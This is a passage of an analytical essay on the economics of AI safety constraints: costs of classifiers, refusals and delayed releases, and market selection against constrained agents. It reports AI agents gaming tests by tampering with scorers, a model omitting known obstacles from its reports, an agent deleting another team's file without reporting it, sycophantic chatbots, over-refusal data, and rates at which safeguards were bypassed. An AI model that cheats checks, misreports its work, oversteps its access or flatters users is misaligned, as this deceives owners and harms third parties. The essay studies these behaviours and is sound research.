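The average loss across customers can hide large losses for a few. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also planned to release the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. Its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has stricter safeguards, which the company says may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). A security tester could lose part of a working day to these safeguards, while somebody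 who uses the model to write advertisements would never notice them.

### Approval, and tasks left undone

Human approval can cost more than automatic checks. Suppose an agent's average task uses $1 of computing, one task in fifty needs approval, and each approval takes two minutes from somebody who earns $60 an hour. Each approval then costs $2, which adds four cents, or 4%, to the average task. That is four times the overhead of Anthropic's newer classifiers, and it doesn't include the time the agent spends waiting. An agent with ten minutes of work to do may wait an hour if the person who has to approve a payment is at lunch.

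The cost would be 0.4% if the agent asked for approval on one task in five hundred, and 40% if it asked on one in five. People who approve many requests may also stop reading them, and the company would then still be paying for their time without getting the oversight.

Safety rules can also leave tasks unfinished, and Microsoft openly accepts this. The draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than break a rule. Suppose an agent has to finish a report by Friday and can get the last figures only by using a colleague's password. Under the code, the report would be late. An agent without the rule would deliver it on time, and a manager who saw only the two delivery dates would prefer that agent.

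How much the company loses depends on how often its rules conflict with the agent's tasks. The company can make these conflicts less frequent by giving the agent proper access to what it needs, which takes some administrative work but leaves the rule intact. Where the rule blocks the only possible way to do a task, the company has to give up the task to keep the rule.

### A model that came out late

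The clearest recent case of delay is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but held it back on 28 September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

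OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Customers would not have had GPT-6.1 Astra before October anyway, so they waited between 17 and 47 extra days for a new top model, depending on the planned release date.

Customers still had other models during the delay. GPT-6 Astra had been available since September, and two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, came out before GPT-6.2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). Customers therefore lost the difference between the models they used and the one they could have used, which GPT-6.2 Astra lets us estimate roughly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Its price per token, the unit of text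 that developers are charged for, is 20% lower (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*). But early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon, so the benchmark may exaggerate what customers were missing. The shelved model may also have been less efficient than its replacement.

The benefit of the delay is harder to judge. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. On that evidence, OpenAI did more to keep alignment from getting worse than to improve it. Some of the time presumably also went into making the model more capable, and that part doesn't count towards the alignment tax.

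The delay caused by alignment work can shrink with practice. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike recalled that OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, and could later do the same in three because it reused data and code. He added that more capable models would eventually need new techniques, which would take time to develop. The GPT-6.1 case fits his point, since an experienced company with its methods in place still had to withhold a model.

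### Putting the costs into one percentage

Extra computing, lost tasks and delay can be added up if each is expressed as a share of what the customer pays for the agent's work over a year:

tax = c + qv + (d/365)g.

Here c is the extra computing and q is the share of tasks the agent wrongly refuses. Somebody has to do each refused task another way, at v times the agent's usual price. The new model arrives d days late, and until then the customer uses an older one that costs a fraction g more for the same work. The formula assumes that the agent's price equals its computing cost.

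For an ordinary customer, c is 1% and q is 0.05%, based on Anthropic's newer figures. Let v be 10, since a person's time is expensive, and suppose one model a year arrives 30 days late, which is within the range for GPT-6.1 Astra. If the newer model's price is 20% lower, the older one costs 25% more, so g is 25%. The tax is then 1% + 0.5% + 2.1%, or about 3.6%, and delay is the largest item. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

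| Case | Extra computing | Lost tasks | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, newer classifiers | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| First-generation classifiers (23.7% computing, 0.38% refusals) | 23.7% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 29.6% |
| Security tester, 5% of tasks wrongly refused | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.1% | 53.1% |
| Older model costs three times as much for the same work | 1.0% | 0.5% | 16.4% | 17.9% |
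| Every model 30 days late, with a new one due every 75 days | 1.0% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 11.5% |

The approval step described earlier would add another 4 points, more than everything else in the first row combined. Thin answers would also add to the cost, but we can't convert a win rate into money without knowing how often a customer has to ask again.

The security tester's row is the most sensitive to a guess, which is the cost of a refused task. If that cost is only twice the agent's price, perhaps because another model will do the task, the 50% falls to 10%. The last row uses the 75 days between the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a developer that is always 30 days late has its customers on an outdated model 40% of the time, so its delays cost about five times as much as a single 30-day delay each year.

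## Whether a constraint protects the buyer or third parties

The estimated 3.6% tax for an ordinary customer includes the cost of safety measures but not the savings from them. A customer choosing between two agents will weigh both, and how much a constraint saves the customer depends on whether it protects the customer or someone else.

### What the buyer counts

For any one constraint, the comparison is

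net cost to the buyer = cost of keeping the constraint − harm it spares the buyer − λ × harm it spares others.

Here λ is the share of the harm to other people that the buyer would have to pay for, through damages, fines or lost business. The selection coefficient, s, is positive when the net cost is positive, because the unconstrained agent is then the better purchase, and negative when the net cost is negative.

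If a constraint mainly protects the buyer, s can be negative without any law or fine. If it mainly protects third parties, the buyer saves almost nothing directly, and s is positive unless λ is large enough for the last term to cover the cost.

Constraints can differ widely on this measure, as four cases with invented numbers show. In each, the buyer pays $1,000 for 1,000 tasks.

A software company uses a coding agent that never fakes test results but needs $40 of extra computing. A less honest agent would fake results on ten tasks, and each fake would cost the company $20 to find and repair. The company's customers would lose another $50.

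A consultancy's agent checks who may see a document before sending it, which costs $20 per 1,000 tasks. Without the check, the agent would leak one client's file in every 100,000 tasks. Each leak would cost the consultancy $1,500 in lost business, an average of $15 per 1,000 tasks, and would cost the client $10,000, an average of $100 per 1,000 tasks.

A hosting company rents out an agent that refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company loses $50 because the agent also turns away some legitimate security work. Without the rule, the agent would help with one attack in every 10 million tasks. Each attack would cost its victims $2 million, an average of $200 per 1,000 tasks.

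A government agency wants an agent to track people's movements. The agent refuses 100 of the 1,000 tasks, and the agency pays $5 to do each refused task another way. Suppose the harm to the people the agent would have watched comes to $800, although that harm has no market price.

| Constraint | Cost | Buyer's harm avoided | Others' harm avoided | Net cost if λ = 0 | Net cost if λ = 50% | λ at which the buyer breaks even |
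|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not faking test results | $40 | $200 | $50 | −$160 | −$185 | none needed |
| Not leaking client data | $20 | $15 | $100 | +$5 | −$45 | 5% |
| Refusing help with attacks | $50 | $0 | $200 | +$50 | −$50 | 25% |
| Refusing surveillance work | $500 | $0 | $800 | +$500 | +$100 | 62.5% |

The software company already wants the constraint. The consultancy is close to indifferent, and an ordinary contract that makes it pay for a small part of a client's losses would lead it to choose the constrained agent. The agency would still prefer the unconstrained agent even if it had to pay for half of the harm.

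Buyers can act only on harm they notice. If the software company discovered one fake in five, it would credit the honest agent with saving $40 instead of $200. The honest agent costs $40 more, so the company would see no advantage in using it.

A rule against helping with attacks inconveniences honest customers, but the harm it is meant to prevent comes from dishonest ones. If each customer paid only for the damage done by its own agents, an honest security firm would owe nothing and would still prefer the agent without the rule. A charge covers all of this harm only if it falls on the hosting company or the developer, which is why the buyer in the earlier example is a hosting company.

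### How often agents cheat their owners

Agents do cheat the people they work for. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 online complaints about agents. A language model sorted them by severity and put 79% in the two mildest categories, "negligible" and "minor". About 17% described damage that was hard to repair, and 3% described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't be used to estimate how common such problems are, because people rarely post about tasks that went well.

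The security company Gray Swan directly measures how often agents cheat. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents 25 ordinary tasks in which they could cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller list of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
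|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The most honest models seem to be among the more capable ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if honesty towards the owner carried a heavy tax. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it is also one of two models that solved the institute's hardest simulated company network. Newer models, which are usually more capable, also tend to cheat less than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model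 that Gray Swan tested did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in size, training data and computing power as well as in honesty. A developer with more money and better researchers may produce models that are both more capable and more honest, even if honesty itself reduces capability. The institute also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for its test, so it tested a less constrained version of GPT-6.2 Astra than customers use. The cheating rates are imprecise too, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating can also raise a model's score on a capability test, so rankings may overstate the capability of the models that cheat most.

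Gray Swan's figures also cover refusing to help with chemical and biological weapons, a constraint that protects third parties. A single attempt to get around the chemical safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% with GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. The three models rank in the same order on biological safeguards and on cheating. If developers cared only about what buyers want, we might expect models that are honest with their owners and careless about everyone else. These three don't fit that pattern, but they come from only two developers, who also have lawsuits and regulators to think about.

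A model can also do well on one buyer-protecting constraint and badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads, even though they cheated more than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

### When a wasteful agent endangers everyone

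Some misconduct by an AI agent harms both its owner and third parties. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026) examines whether the owner's losses are enough to limit it. In this model from the Bank for International Settlements, each firm gives its computing capacity to an AI agent whose objective includes both the firm's profit and a score the firm doesn't value, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work. The agent chooses how much capacity to divert to the score. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely.

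In Pinter's main example, capacity is 1 and the agent diverts an amount X such that

m × 0.2 × (1 − X)^(−0.8) = 0.023/(0.1 + X).

The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting a little more, and the right side is what it gains in score. The disaster would destroy 99% of income, and m is the share of income that people expect to keep after allowing for that risk:

m = 1 − 0.99 × (1 − e^(−5X)).

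If the risk of disaster is fixed, the economy has only one equilibrium, because prices discourage agents from diverting more capacity. As they divert more, the capacity left for useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable. Firms also hire fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall, which makes useful work still more profitable. If useful capacity halves, its marginal value rises by 59% at the old wage and by 74% once wages have adjusted.

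But the risk of disaster rises with diversion. A disaster would reduce profits but not affect the agent's score, so when agents expect others to divert a lot, useful work looks less worthwhile to each of them. The equations then have three solutions, two of them stable. In one stable solution, agents divert 3% of capacity and the chance of disaster is about 14%. In the other, they divert 87%, the chance of disaster is about 99%, and output is a third lower even before the disaster. The third solution, at 35%, acts as a tipping point. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, their choices push the economy towards 87%.

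The number 0.023 is the weight the agent gives to its score. In this example, agents with a weight below about 0.017 divert nothing, so an agent can have a bad goal and never act on it. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains.

Every owner loses income in a disaster, but no single owner can noticeably change the risk, so owners have too little reason to prevent one, even though they have a reason to prevent waste in their own firms. In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make faking harder. If all firms check more, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. People are still better off if firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to checks. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people overall. The result can reverse in an economy with two sectors,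 where more capacity in one sector may make useful work in the other so valuable that total diversion falls.

Concentration could also help or hurt. A provider that controlled the agents of many firms would have reason to divert less, because more of the disaster's cost would fall on its own clients, but it would also recognise that useful work raises those clients' wage bills, which is a reason to divert more.

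The model describes incentives, not selection, because firms cannot switch to another AI provider and so honest agents cannot gain market share. The two stable outcomes also depend on the assumption that a disaster reduces profits by a larger proportion than the agent's score. If both fell by the same proportion, the feedback would disappear.

Nobody has measured the quantities in the model, so Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. This is weak evidence, because the low diversion comes largely from the language models' own answers. Two of the four, going by their labels, were Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, which cheated most in Gray Swan's test. Pinter could also get three equilibria again by combining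 values from within the ranges given in one answer.

### Buyers who dislike protection

Many people dislike a constraint against flattery, although it protects them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred a flattering chatbot and credited it with more integrity. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

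Flattery appeals to users only up to a point. Users in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an ordinary chatbot 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, and an objective version 3.76 and 3.73, but they exchanged about as many messages with each. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people, if anything, disliked a chatbot that was more flattering than the ordinary one. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, but not because it flattered them more.

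These results suggest that developers have already found roughly the amount of flattery people like. If so, making a chatbot more flattering would gain a developer little, but making it much more candid could lose customers. Under the accounting rule, the user overlooks the harm that candour prevents and counts candour as a drawback, so s can be positive for a constraint that protects the buyer.

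Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, are an extreme case. Someone who uses a chatbot for business advice may eventually notice that the advice lost money, but with a companion the conversation is the product, and a rule that makes it disagree or suggest calling a friend removes part of what the user came for. The harm can also strengthen demand. The title of the paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* indicates how, since someone who finds other people tiring has more reason to return to the app. Families have sued Character.AI over the deaths of young users, but a lawsuit raises the company's costs without changing what its users enjoy.

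### Users, purchasers and deployers

"The buyer" is not always one person. For example, a teenager may use a companion app that a parent pays for. The user works with the agent, the purchaser pays for it, and the deployer builds it into a product or service. Selection depends on who decides whether to keep the agent.

An employee may enjoy an assistant that praises every plan, while the employer would rather hear which plans are bad. A candid assistant can make up for being less pleasant if the employer chooses by results, but a flattering one has the advantage if the employer asks staff which assistant they like.

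When a shop deploys an agent to answer customers' questions, the customers use the agent, but the shop chooses it. A rule against misleading customers protects the agent's users, but from the shop's point of view they are third parties, because the shop counts their losses only to the extent that they complain, sue or stop buying.

Large companies can have the same problem internally. One agent in Gray Swan's test had to free up storage that several teams shared. According to Faisal, it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The team that ran the agent got its space, but the company as a whole would want to prevent such deletions.

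Deployers often have more reason to care about safety constraints than individual users do, because angry customers complain to them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues that companies need to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". This matters especially when a company runs an openly available model on its own computers, since it can't rely on the original developer to monitor what the model does.

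### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon, as a buyer of Anthropic's models, objected to constraints that mainly protect third parties. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

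When an ordinary customer dislikes a constraint and buys from somebody else, the seller loses only that customer. The designation also makes Claude less attractive to other customers. Suppose a contractor does 30% of its work for the Pentagon, and running a second AI system for that part would add 5% to its total spending on AI. Claude would then have to be worth about 7% more than its rival on the remaining work. Otherwise, the contractor would do better to use the rival for everything.

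The usual remedy is for the government to make a private buyer pay for the harm it does to others. That is also harder here because the buyer is part of the government, so courts and legislators have to restrain it.

The courts have so far reached different conclusions because the Pentagon used two legal grounds. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider continuing to use Claude in its systems a national-security risk covered by the law.

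On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon, "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other developers draw the same conclusion, some may drop similar constraints before any buyer objects.

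Anthropic had the $200 million contract directly at stake, but the effect on selection depends more on its other customers. Contractors have a new reason to choose a rival. Customers who object to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance may prefer a company that tried to prevent them, and the two groups could end up with different suppliers. One could test which effect is larger by comparing how many contractors, and how many similar companies without Pentagon work, renewed with Anthropic before and after the designation.

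## When a cost turns into a shrinking market share

A buyer who finds the constrained agent slightly worse value will choose it less often. Whether constrained agents then disappear depends on whether they lose some customers once and keep the rest, or lose a further share of those remaining every period.

### One tax, two outcomes

Suppose a quarter of buyers reconsider their agent each period and the rest keep theirs. Without the alignment tax, those who reconsider would split evenly between the constrained and unconstrained agents. The tax multiplies their odds of choosing the constrained agent by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

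If these buyers compare the products afresh, the odds are 0.82 to 1, so 0.82/1.82, or 45%, choose the constrained agent. The constrained share x then follows

next x = 0.75x + 0.25 × 0.45.

If constrained agents hold 45% of the market, their share stays there, and from any other starting share the gap to 45% shrinks by a quarter each period. Constrained agents survive because buyers also care about other things, such as writing style, which matter more to many buyers than the tax.

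Now suppose buyers also follow current popularity, perhaps because each one starts from whatever a randomly chosen colleague uses. Their odds of choosing the constrained agent are then 0.82 × x/(1 − x), which gives

next x = 0.75x + 0.25 × 0.82x/(0.82x + 1 − x).

The constrained agent's share keeps falling because, whatever that share is, a smaller fraction of the buyers who reconsider choose it. Its market odds drop by about 5% per period, which is roughly the quarter of buyers who reconsider times the 0.2. At that rate, a fall in share from 90% to 10%, which is an 81-fold fall in the odds, takes ln(81)/0.05, or about 88 periods.

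| Period | Constrained share, fresh comparison | Constrained share, following popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 48% | 84% |
| 50 | 45% | 41% |
| 88 | 45% | 10% |

For about the first 46 periods, constrained agents appear to do worse in the market where they survive than in the one where they are dying out. A steep early fall in market share is therefore poor evidence of compounding.

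When the tax compounds, the selection coefficient is approximately

s ≈ share of buyers who reconsider × tax × sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the fall in the log odds of choosing the constrained agent for each percentage point of tax. The 3.6% tax estimated earlier for an ordinary customer would produce the 0.2 used here if each point cut the odds by 5.4%.

Real buyers may be much less sensitive to price. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. At that rate, a compounding 3.6% tax would take about 8,000 periods to reduce constrained agents from 90% to 10%. But this compares different models, and expensive models are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), 20% of 69 paying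 ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. That implies more than ten times the sensitivity, so the same decline would take about 600 periods, though answers to hypothetical questions are a rough guide to what people do.

### What makes the loss compound

Most markets probably lie between fresh comparison and pure imitation. Let w measure how strongly today's market odds carry over into the next choice:

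odds of choosing the constrained agent = 0.82 × (x/(1 − x))^w.

The weight w measures how much buyers follow popularity, from 0, where they compare the agents afresh, to 1, where they follow it fully. For any w below 1, the market settles at odds of e^(−0.2/(1 − w)).

| Carry-over w | Where the constrained share settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 0% |

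So a small tax can leave constrained agents with almost no market share even if it doesn't fully compound. If w is above 1, there is a tipping point instead. At w = 1.1, constrained agents gain share if they hold more than 88% of the market and lose share if they hold less.

Besides imitation, reinvestment and usage data also contribute to carry-over. A developer that loses revenue has less to spend on its next model. If a 10% fall in its market odds lowers that model's odds of being chosen by about 5%, reinvestment alone contributes 0.5 to w. Usage data has a similar effect, because a developer with more customers sees more of its agents' failures and can fix them sooner.

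Agents that choose or train other agents could speed this up. A person may reconsider which assistant to use once a year, while an agent that hires other agents can choose again for every task. If developers also train new models on the output of popular ones, the new models inherit the popular models' habits. Agents won't necessarily choose against constrained agents, though. Pasch (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* that language models acting as judges rate refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users do.

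### What slows or stops it

Switching costs reduce the share of buyers who reconsider. If one in twenty reconsidered each period instead of one in four, the fall from 90% to 10% would take about 440 periods instead of 88, but it would still happen. Switching costs seem low for chatbots, since 82% of the 170 people surveyed by Awan and colleagues had used at least two in the past six months. Habit may do more to slow switching, since those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who came to it from another chatbot rated it 2.82. The survey recruited mainly through technology forums, so it is weak evidence about casual users.

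A shortage of computing capacity can protect constrained agents for a while. If the unconstrained supplier can serve only 60% of demand, customers must take the other 40% elsewhere or wait, whatever the size of the tax. This protection ends when the supplier gets more chips.

A capability gap can change the sign of s. If a constrained agent's greater capability multiplies its odds by e^0.3, a tax that multiplies them by e^(−0.2) still leaves it ahead, and any compounding then widens its lead. This holds only while the capability advantage lasts. In the model quevivasbien describes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a developer with an overwhelming advantage can spend more on safety, but a slight advantage may be the worst case, because rivals then find it worthwhile to cut safety to catch up.

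### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied selection to real language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each market ran for 25 rounds with 20 agents. The agents were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

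Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and nothing for the text it wrote. In the token market, it paid 1 unit per token and nothing for mistakes. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it. Claude created the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of an agent chosen at random from the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor Claude knew the payment rules, and the agents had no memory and got no feedback, so none of them could plan to cheat.

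A third, neutral market had no money. Two random agents left each round, and rewritten copies of other random agents replaced them, which shows the effect of rewriting alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times.

| Market | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

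The first-round averages imply that the two paying markets began about equally harsh. A typical agent lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. The accuracy market then produced prompts such as "Double-check your calculations", while the token market produced "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token markets, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

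Accuracy collapsed because this model multiplies large numbers better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral market. Charging for tokens selected against writing out the steps, which eliminated most of the correct answers. The neutral results suggest that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, although that trend could be due to chance. If it is real, selection in the token market had to overcome it, and rewriting produced part of the gain in the accuracy market.

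The customer in the token market paid the same 100 units throughout, so each correct answer cost 270 at the start and 1,000 at the end. A real customer who checked the answers would leave long before that. The result applies where the buyer notices a cost but not the quality it produces. A safety check that uses tokens and prevents rare or hidden harm fits this description well. In the accuracy market, by contrast, the surviving agents were expensive ones, because the market charged for mistakes.

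Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, and none of the agents had a safety rule. They built compounding into the market by copying the most profitable prompts, so the experiment shows how compounding affects a quality the market doesn't price, but not how often compounding happens in real markets. They did not test a market that priced both tokens and accuracy, which is what most companies would want.

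Buyers of AI services face a milder version of the same problem. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared the same openly available models on different hosting companies and found that providers with higher prices tended to be faster, but price did not indicate how well a provider would do a particular task. Routing software can now choose a model for each query. A router that measures quality compares models afresh and reduces carry-over, but one that uses only price and speed would select much as the token market did.

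### Votes against refusals

People dislike refusals when they see an alternative. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 votes cast before 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to their own request.

| Type of response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |
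| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against normal answers. Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, after controlling for factors including the models involved and the length of the answers. Voters were slightly more forgiving when OpenAI's moderation software flagged the request as potentially harmful, choosing the refusal 11% of the time instead of 7%. But 70% of the ethical refusals were to requests the software had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

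The effect on a whole product is much smaller because refusals are rare. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the responses in these data. A model that refused that often would have a vote share about one percentage point lower than one that never did. At 0.05%, the rate for Anthropic's newer classifiers, the difference would be about 0.02 points.

Votes are also an imperfect stand-in for purchases. A voter loses nothing by preferring the bolder answer, whereas a company may worry about what the same model would tell its customers. But votes could also understate the harm of refusing, since one refusal at a bad moment could make a customer leave for good. Arena voters respond to presentation too, and when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and formatting, the ranking of models changed.

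Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more often than open ones but still held larger shares, because their answers were better. Open models competed mainly on risky requests. We would expect this pattern if the capability gap were larger than the tax.

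### Did users move?

The best-documented shift followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% that day, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on 27 February and 51% the next day, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the change to a boycott.

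The dispute probably caused much of this jump, given the timing. It doesn't explain all of Claude's growth, because Claude had already climbed about 100 places in Apple's rankings during the preceding month and had recently added a way to import memories from other chatbots. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose 9%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, and its number of daily American users was only 2% lower at the end of the weekend than the week before. Claude gained users, but by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for it, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

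ChatGPT fell below half of the market that June (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), but its rivals were growing before the Pentagon deal, so it would be a mistake to blame the deal. In app data that Fortune (2026) published weeks before it, Gemini had grown from 14.7% to 25.2%. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had grown from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year. Grok users in the survey by Awan and colleagues gave its content policy as their main reason for using it, yet they were less satisfied overall than users of Claude or ChatGPT.

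Grok is also the clearest case of a safety failure that did not drive users away at first. In early January 2026, while politicians condemned its sexualised images of real people, it rose from 44th to fourth place in Apple's App Store, according to Sherwood News. xAI later restricted the feature. Downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, as Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* reports. Some of the fall would probably have happened without the restriction, because January was an exceptional peak and, as Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) notes, competing chatbots kept growing strongly.

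Strictness and growth can also coincide without either causing the other. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 leading models on the same prompts about biological research and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Models accessed through Anthropic's own service were among the strictest, in the same spring that Claude was gaining users. Most customers never ask about pathogens, so they would hardly notice these refusals.

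### Data that would show compounding

A developer could measure the tax by offering two versions of one model, with and without a constraint, to random groups of customers. To find out whether the tax compounds, the developer would have to vary the constrained version's starting share. It could introduce both versions in many separate workplaces, with 80% of users starting on the constrained version in half of them and 20% in the others, and let people switch.

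In the example with a quarter reconsidering, the two groups would be at 47% and 44% after ten periods if people compared the options afresh. If people followed popularity instead, the groups would be at 70% and 13%, and the odds in both would fall at about the same rate. If the groups moved further apart in log odds, w would be above 1 and there would be a tipping point.

Such an experiment would capture imitation among colleagues but not reinvestment, which depends on a developer's total revenue. Outages and chip shortages could help in studying reinvestment, because they can make a constrained developer lose customers for reasons unrelated to its safety rules. If its market share recovers within a few months and its next model is as competitive as before, one loss is not leading to further losses. If its share stays down and its next model falls further behind, the developer could eventually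 lose most of its market because of even a small tax.

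## Fines, audits and liability

A government can slow or reverse such a decline by penalizing defectors, the agents or developers that drop a constraint others keep. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the chance of facing it changes as defectors become more common.
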